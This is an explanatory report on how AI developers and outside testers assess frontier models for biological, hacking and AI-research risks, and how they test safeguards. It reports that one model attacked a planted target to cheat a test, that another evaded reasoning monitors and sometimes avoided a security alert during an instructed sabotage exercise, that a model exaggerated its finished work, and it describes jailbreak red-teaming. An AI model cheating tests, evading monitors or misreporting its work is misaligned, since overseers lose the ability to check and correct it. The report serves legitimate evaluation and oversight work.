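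The human testers also found weaknesses that multiple-choice scores can't reveal. Mythos 5.1 seldom had original ideas, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. It presented guesses as measurements, and some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten. It also played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic considered these weaknesses serious enough to keep the model below the novel-weapons threshold, though it admitted some uncertainty. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version was somewhat worse in these respects than the released model, so the exercise may have understated what the released model could do.

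The automated tests would have shown little of this. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, against 0.80 and 0.87 for Opus 5. The tests for novel weapons had also stopped changing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, dates the newest automated one to May 2026.

Testing Mythos 5.1 provided some support for Anthropic's earlier decision on Opus 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but still judged it to be below the threshold. If Anthropic is right about both the ranking and the threshold, Opus 5 was below it too. The July conclusion was therefore probably correct, although Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released Opus 5.

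### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic didn't repeat the shortcut with the next Opus model. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 in biology and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold but gave it the wider biological safeguards of the Fable models.

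Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Anthropic also used Opus 5.5's result from a human-run exercise for comparison when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to details quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

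The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again judged the model to be below the threshold.

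| Model (2026) | Human-run biology tests | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5, June | Yes | Wider |
| Sonnet 5, June | No | Standard for known weapons |
| Opus 5, July | No | Standard for known weapons |
| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1, September | Yes | Wider |
| Opus 5.5, September | Yes | Wider |

Opus 5 is the exception in this table because its scores were similar to those of the Mythos models, but it received the testing and safeguards of a weaker model. It also has no figure in working days, the only scale Anthropic has since used to compare its models' help to human teams.

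thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have put it above. This also weakens any argument from a stronger sibling. A developer can show that one model is no better than another without knowing where the threshold is, but it can't show how much room is left between them and the threshold.

### When the tests for AI research ran out

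Anthropic stopped running one set of tests for automated AI research while it still judged its models to be below the threshold. The company had used the tests to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. By July, Opus 5 had exceeded the top human mark on all but two of the tests, and Anthropic reported its scores only for comparison. The company didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1.

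Models already scored near the maximum on most of the tasks, so the results could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's experience of using each new model in their daily work. For Mythos 5.1, it collected examples of the model falling short of a good researcher, such as stating guesses as facts or exaggerating how much of a task it had finished. Anthropic also tracked its models' general ability over time and estimated how much AI was speeding up its research.

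This evidence is more relevant than a coding test but harder to check from outside. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons, and removed many from the public version of its August risk report. The gaps in that version are best read as unreported results rather than as evidence that Anthropic did not test.

The change also left more room for disagreement near the threshold, which a model can reach if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated when it released Mythos 5.2 that progress had sped up 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 recalculations behind the estimate. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold. thezvi argues that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from these results. Progress can speed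 up for reasons other than automation, which makes Anthropic's position easier to defend, but only slightly, because the estimate is so close to a doubling.

A day after the release, Anthropic updated the documents for its share offering to state that it had met the threshold for AI research, having previously placed itself below it. It made this change without a new test of the released model. The policy applies to acceleration that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, so it didn't withdraw its judgement of Mythos 5.2 itself.

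### Re-testing a model after release

Public examples of a developer re-testing a released, unchanged model are rare. The clearest one in Anthropic's cards was almost accidental. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions so that newer models could use their full reasoning settings, and it published new scores for two models already on sale.

| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
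|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

A change in the test software moved Opus 5 from 0.03 ahead of Mythos 5 to 0.04 behind, so neither version of the test can show which model is stronger. Anthropic doesn't consider either difference meaningful, which seems right. But in July, the old scores were part of the case that the two models were about equal on automated tests.

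More often, developers reprint the old scores. The cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, published more than three weeks apart, give identical results for Mythos 5 on the virology questions and the AI research tasks. This makes sense if readers only want a comparison under the same conditions, but it can't show whether better prompts or tools have since made the older model more capable.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports could fill part of this gap, since they cover older models too. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on models other than the most capable ones. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out, so the next report may be the first to assess Opus 5 as a released model.

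Developers re-test updated models more often. In August 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* includes new results for biology, autonomy and hacking. Some of the biology tests checked that the model hadn't reached the next level of danger. A year later, Anthropic was releasing a major model every few weeks, and it ran its slowest tests only on the models it considered its strongest.

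Some changes after a release don't affect what the model can do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85%, but kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. The company needed to check whether dangerous requests now got through the filters. Running the virology questions again would have revealed nothing new, because the model was the same.

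### How other developers carry results over

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reuse earlier results, but their rules depend more on whether a new model derives from one they have already assessed. Anthropic instead compared the abilities of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

Comparing models' abilities can catch a dangerous skill that one of them picked up in fine-tuning, as long as the tests can distinguish between the models. Anthropic's automated biology tests could no longer do so.

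OpenAI's 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with o3 was stronger than the comparison that determined the ranking for Opus 5. OpenAI used a version of gpt-oss that it had retrained as an attacker might, while the Opus 5 comparison used an early snapshot that had failed to finish its work.

Many developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. This finding predates all the Claude models compared above.

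It also counts what companies report, which can differ from what they test. xAI released Grok 4 that same month without a system card, then published one in August with results from biology and hacking tests. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had skipped those tests or just not published the results.

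## Models above a threshold: which tests are retired and which replace them

A developer can treat a model as above a threshold without establishing that it is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to keep it from helping with biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outscored its predecessor on some of the proxy tests, and some outside experts who probed it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

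Anthropic judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. After that launch, it decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It prepared before seeing the results because it wanted to be ready early and expected the first version of the protections to need debugging.

Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and said it might return to the older ones if the model did not. It also said that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether it has passed. Fourteen months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still found it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons, and it kept treating its models as if they did.

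### When the exact answer stops mattering

The Opus 5 card also says more generally that determining precisely whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential" if Anthropic already has the protections that threshold calls for. The company may then discuss the question in less detail. This makes sense by the value-of-information test, because the answer wouldn't change how Anthropic releases the model.

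Anthropic had reasoned similarly in November 2025 about automated AI research. Its policy at the time required a written argument that a model was well enough aligned or monitored once the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores at which simple tests could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic decided to write such an argument for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it could comply with the policy without judging borderline cases. It no longer expected to rely much on the tests.

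Most of Anthropic's tests at that time were *rule-out* tests, which could show that a model lacked a dangerous ability but not that it had one. To *rule in* the ability, a test had to require reliable success on tasks much closer to the real danger. When rule-out tests can no longer show that a developer's models lack the ability, the developer may need a long laboratory trial to show that they have it, and can often put the safeguards in place in less time than the trial would take.

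Anthropic still runs some easy-to-run tests for the threshold it treats as crossed. For Opus 5, it ran three automated biology evaluations on known weapons, making only the changes needed to keep the software working. One consists of the two long virology tasks, on which Opus 5 reached 0.80, the score Anthropic calls notable. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had counted a score above 0.80 as a rule-in result. Reaching that mark no longer leads to new protections because they are already in place.

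Such scores show roughly how models change from one release to the next. They are less useful for measuring the most a model can do, because AISI's hacking results suggest that an unchanged set-up underestimates the newest models most.

Anthropic has retired other tests. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice troubleshooting questions, well above the human experts, and the biological risk tests for Opus 5 no longer include these questions.

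### Hacking: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra, but then kept testing the model. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, having placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It immediately tightened security and stepped up testing of its safeguards, and it announced its conclusion the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had run more tests and now believed Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

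OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this conclusion. OpenAI had retired its two automated tests for the High level, an internal set of hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. It now uses six harder tests, four public and two internal, along with exercises led by its own security experts. Irregular, the outside security company, ran three test suites of its own. The table gives some of the results.

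| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

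Models already score at or near the maximum on some of the replacement tests. SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, and Astra solved almost all of it. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 78% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Opus 5 on the same test, with slightly different scoring.

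OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of old flaws inflated the perfect score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through another public flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, dismisses the 100% score but agrees with the Critical rating, partly because Astra kept finding new flaws in tests about old ones.

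New flaws solve the memory problem only temporarily. The 20 in OpenAI's version are now public, so later models may learn about them in training, and OpenAI will have to keep replacing them.

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from exercises on real, widely used software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and could run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control of the system, starting from an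 ordinary user's account.

Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's experts allowed web access and Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

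One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI reported two successes and Irregular reported none, so it is unclear whether the model met this criterion. OpenAI seems to have chosen the stricter classification, which is safer if the choice turns out to be wrong.

### Biology: old tests for High, new ones for Critical

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and still runs the tests for that level. Each test has an indicative threshold based on how well human experts do.

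| Test for the High level | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Troubleshooting published lab instructions | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab instructions | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Refusals make these scores hard to interpret. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on what the model knows. On the 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra gave 38 correct answers, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. The indicative threshold of 48 correct answers falls between 38 and 54, so the result doesn't show whether Astra's knowledge reaches it. The gap between the raw and adjusted scores will grow as OpenAI trains its models to refuse more. The company attributes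 the largest jumps in the adjusted scores mainly to safety training rather than to new ability. A helpful-only model would give a clearer answer, and OpenAI used one in its tests for the Critical level.

The uncertainty has little practical effect at the High level because OpenAI applies the safeguards anyway. The company is considering retiring the multiple-choice test and the test on unpublished instructions, since models may have saturated both. It also allows that laboratory trials may eventually show that High was the wrong classification.

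The only test on which Astra stayed below the indicative threshold is based on the same LAB-Bench questions that Opus 4.5 had nearly mastered. OpenAI removed the answer choices, so the model has to explain in its own words what went wrong. The results can't be compared closely because they come from different models, but they suggest a developer can sometimes get more use out of a saturated test by changing its format.

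The tests for the Critical level matter more because OpenAI still relies on low scores there. Before it began testing Astra, OpenAI had been working to replace two of its three Critical-level tests. Neither was saturated, and Astra scored far below the indicative threshold on both, but they had flaws that would have made a high score hard to interpret too.

One of them asked the model to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without telling it that only one did. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test software. With that information, a model can score about 20% by guessing, against an indicative threshold of 30%, but Astra scored zero.

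The other retired test graded the model's DNA designs against predictions from other AI models instead of laboratory measurements. As scores rose, OpenAI would have found it harder to tell whether its model had improved at biology or had only learned to match the grading models' errors. Astra scored 11% on this test, and the threshold was 90%.

OpenAI kept a test on assembling virus shells and added three based on unpublished laboratory data:

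| Test for the Critical level | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Virus-shell assembly (kept) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Protein function (new) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Virus and host interaction (new) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (new; lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These scores include results from a helpful-only model on the new tests, so refusals probably don't explain why they are low. Astra scored 0.10 higher than Sol on protein function and about the same on virus shells and virus-host interaction.

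The new tests are a clear improvement because they compare the model's predictions with real measurements that it can't have memorised. OpenAI set the thresholds for these tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it calls them preliminary.

The tests also cover only part of the Critical level. In a two-day workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped OpenAI define the main bottlenecks, which include original ideas, design, laboratory help, operational help and automation. All four tests concern design. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, saw more progress on a different kind of work, in which agents rebuild AI tools for biology from published papers. The helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. OpenAI plans to test more of the ways a model could contribute to a new threat. Until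 it does, the four low scores are reasonable evidence that Astra isn't yet an expert designer, but weaker evidence that it is below the Critical level as a whole.

### AI research: replacing tests below the threshold

OpenAI judged Astra to be below even the High level for AI self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. It had already replaced the tests in this area when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Models were starting to saturate one of the old tests, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, so failing one didn't necessarily mean a lack of skill.

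The new tests are longer and more realistic jobs, such as speeding up code for OpenAI's own chips, or improving an existing model in five hours on a single processor. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, or 32 bugs. OpenAI reports that this is still below the indicative threshold for High. However, only nine bugs are left, so OpenAI may soon be unable to use the test to rule that level out.

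For its machine-learning competition test, OpenAI kept the most informative of the old problems and replaced the rest with ones released in 2025 and 2026. It acknowledges that the new version is closer to saturation than the original but considers the results more informative.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that Astra improved on Sol in all these tests. It criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how to interpret the results, and says it is unclear what score would require the company to react. This gap matters more for AI research than for hacking, because OpenAI still uses the AI research tests to argue that Astra lacks a dangerous ability.

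### What is left to test above the highest threshold

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. If Astra's successor solved Irregular's seven hardest challenges, its classification for hacking would stay the same, but OpenAI would still have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI is preparing for the next level, Critical, by working through four scenarios for how someone might misuse a model at that level and listing safeguards it could add.

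Hacking tests have other uses once they no longer determine a model's classification. OpenAI designed Sandbox Bench partly to find out which of its internal defences to strengthen first. These defences are only the first barrier a model would meet, but each successful break-in shows where a model might start.

OpenAI also uses ExploitBench to judge *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its refusals. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench without safeguards, so the test can no longer measure gains in its ability, but it can still be useful for measuring safeguards. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, so a much lower score under a jailbreak means the attacker got past the refusals but lost much of the model's ability. When OpenAI tried previously reported hacking jailbreaks, none led to a successful attack on the benchmark.

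ExploitGym, the exercise behind the Hugging Face breach, now also tests whether a model cheats. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target in the surrounding test system, which a model could attack to cheat. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusual conditions. The commentary on the card suggests that Astra may have recognised the trap. If so, the result would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves when it thinks it can cheat undetected.

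Developers also need to test models above a threshold for abilities that could defeat the safeguards. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble, so it measured how well the model can control what it writes there. In one exercise, researchers told models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5.

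OpenAI then instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of its internal systems without alerting the monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning. When a monitor designed for the exercise could also see its actions, Astra almost never carried out the sabotage undetected. But in some runs it avoided the top-priority alert that would have paged OpenAI's security team. The framework sets no capability threshold for evading monitors, even though the safety of a model cleared with safeguards depends on effective monitoring.

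### From measuring ability to attacking the safeguards

Six of the seven main points in OpenAI's summary of the Astra launch concern safeguards, monitoring or the model's behaviour, and only one concerns a dangerous capability the model has reached. The system card is more balanced, but it also shows how much work now goes into attacking the safeguards.

OpenAI tested whether old jailbreaks still worked on Astra, tried variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 processors or their equivalent, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its filters, which ordinary users can't see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to give some help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

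On a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI expected Sol to do worse because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and in everyday use Astra also has filters and account monitoring that this test left out.

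Anthropic tests its safeguards in a similar way. For Opus 5, it set up an automated attacker that could send the protected model up to 400 requests per task. The attacker learned which requests the filters had blocked and could go back to an earlier point to try something else. Each task had a goal that software could check, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to a remote server. Anthropic reports that the attacker's success rate was very low, similar to the rate for Fable 5.

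Safeguard tests can also continue between launches. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it turned an earlier trial into a continuing bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks that work across many kinds of dangerous request. It also works with companies that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Few capability tests run this continuously, and few developers can address a bad capability result as quickly as they can update a filter.

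### Is it still worth measuring ability?

There is a good case for this shift. A successful jailbreak shows the developer a flaw to fix, whereas another test of a threshold it already treats as crossed is unlikely to change anything. Capability tests can also be dangerous to run, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Developers can keep a few low-effort automated tests to track trends in capabilities and focus the rest of their effort on the protections.

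The main objection is that safeguards can fail, and the damage then depends on how capable the model is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests from both before and after they add protections. In its example, two models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1, both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The chemistry scores alone would have hidden that difference. Testing only compliance would have left the researchers with no measure of what an attacker could gain by getting past o1's refusals.

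In simplified form,

risk = chance that the safeguards fail × harm if they fail.

Suppose a developer cuts the chance of safeguard failure from 2% to 1%, but its new model raises the possible harm from 100 units to 300. The expected harm rises from 2 units to 3, even though every safeguard test shows an improvement. A developer that records only that both models are "above the threshold" would miss this increase.

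Which threshold a model has crossed also still matters. Less than three weeks after Astra, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High for hacking, not Critical, and gave them the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI couldn't have justified weaker protections for the two models without some measure of their capabilities.

So far, OpenAI has mostly avoided this problem in hacking. Some of the tests, such as Sandbox Bench and Irregular's FrontierCyber, still left room for higher scores, and the exercises on real software were timed, so the company can compare Astra's times with those of later models. OpenAI is in a weaker position in biology. If it retires the two High-level tests it thinks are saturated, it will have two left at that level, and Astra is already well above the indicative threshold on one of them. The Critical tests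 don't replace the retired ones because they measure help for experts working on new threats, while the High level covers help for novices working on known threats.

Safeguards designed for a model at the High threshold could also become less effective as the model moves further past it. Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that a novice would need help many times over a long period. Anthropic built its 2025 protections around this assumption and didn't intend them to block every dangerous fact. OpenAI is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. But a more capable model might give a novice the same help in far fewer exchanges, leaving monitors fewer chances to notice. In 2025, Anthropic listed how long an attacker would need access as one of the uncertainties it would keep assessing. Developers could test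 this by giving novices a harmless but equally difficult laboratory task and comparing those limited to ten exchanges with a helpful-only model to those with unlimited access.

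## What outside testers add after a model is cleared

Developers choose most of the tests, report the results, and decide whether their own models pass. Outsiders can check this by testing the model or reviewing the developer's evidence. They need the developer's permission to use a model before its release. Afterwards, anyone can test a model that is on sale, but usually only with its safeguards in place.

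### Who tests, and with what access

The UK and the US both have government testing institutes. The British institute, AISI, studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, arranges testing with American companies and also evaluates Chinese models.

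Among non-profits, METR focuses on how well models can work and do research by themselves, and SecureBio focuses on biology. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's pre-release assessments for leading AI companies, the tests it licenses to several of them, and its contracts with CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Licensing makes results easier to compare between companies because they run the same tests, but it also means that SecureBio earns money from companies whose models it judges.

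What outsiders can find out depends mostly on their access:

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Tests the developer didn't publish |
| The model as customers use it | What an ordinary user can get from it | Abilities hidden by refusals and filters |
| Downloadable weights | Ability with any tools, retraining or token budget they can afford | The developer's own unpublished results |
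| A helpful-only or pre-release version | Ability without refusals, or before the public has access | Changes made before release |
| Internal documents | Whether the public account matches the evidence behind it | Anything the developer withholds |

Refusals are a particular problem for outside testers who have only the public version of a model. SecureBio combines several biology tests into one index, and some newer models score lower on it than older models from the same family because they refuse more questions. Someone who saw only the scores might think the newer models were worse at biology. SecureBio avoided this problem for GPT-6 Astra by testing a helpful-only version.

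### Checking the developer's argument

An outside review can find problems in a developer's evidence without running new tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Models had saturated most of the company's tests in this area, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

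METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer in the employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, far too high for a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, following up only on the worrying answers creates the same bias as rerunning a test only after a bad score. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person had never answered the question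 directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically. Anthropic's current threshold covers this possibility better, because a model can also reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles.

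METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the months Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Only a review after release can use such a record. The record is good evidence about what many customers try to do, but weaker evidence about a rare attacker, who would have good reason to hide their activity.

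METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had given selected partners a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

In September 2026, another group of outside researchers reviewed Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Based on public evidence, they agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it. But they objected that Anthropic relied heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, and those three disagreed about how useful it was. With a panel that small, replacing one person could change the overall impression.

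The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5.1 on the RNA design task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost a customer $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that such work pays about $150 to $250 an hour. By the reviewers' estimate, the participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

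That comparison is rough, because a dollar of tokens and a dollar of a scientist's time don't buy the same amount of work. But a larger token budget might help here, as it did in AISI's hacking tests, because the model can check its predictions against measurements it has set aside. Anthropic could test this by repeating the task with 10 million tokens, which would cost about $500 per attempt at list price.

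The reviewers' third objection was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks. Frontier Design Group had run one of the biology exercises with Anthropic, but that was not an outside judgement on the whole case. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside body to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. They cited SecureBio's assessment of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example. Such a review requires no new laboratory work, so it could suit a company that releases a major model every few weeks, if it takes less time than METR's nine-week review.

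### Testing Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Outsiders can also combine results from several testers. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI did this for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. Anthropic had described a leap both in finding software flaws and in turning them into working attacks, and Epoch AI examined the two skills separately.

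For the second skill, Epoch AI put about fifteen hacking tests on a common scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, though Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better at developing attacks.

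Epoch AI also corrected for faults in the tests. ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% would let an attacker run code of their choice. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 successes, as a perfect score. Without that correction, models would seem to have more room for improvement than they do.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so part of the increase may have come from searching harder. In curl, widely used and heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage was probably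 fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the first comparisons used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April.

AISI tested this later version on two simulated attacks, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.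 Testing only the early checkpoint would have given outside testers a misleading picture of the model that partners used.

Because AISI tests models from many companies, it can also estimate how quickly a clearance goes out of date. In November 2025, it estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. After six months, the time horizon of the best new models would be about 1.7 times as long at the first rate and 2.4 times as long at the second, so a developer that had planned its safety buffer around the first would need a wider buffer or more frequent tests.

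Reviews based on public evidence work best for standard tests with automatic marking. In an earlier study of biological risk testing, Epoch AI found that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies hadn't published enough about their other evaluations for an outsider to interpret the results clearly. Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons now depend mainly on exercises with human experts, so outsiders need more access than they once did to check the most important evidence.

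### Government tests after a public release

Outside testing of Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to change a model it had already released. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after clearing it with safeguards. Amazon then found a jailbreak that reportedly gave users the abilities of the restricted Mythos 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

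On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

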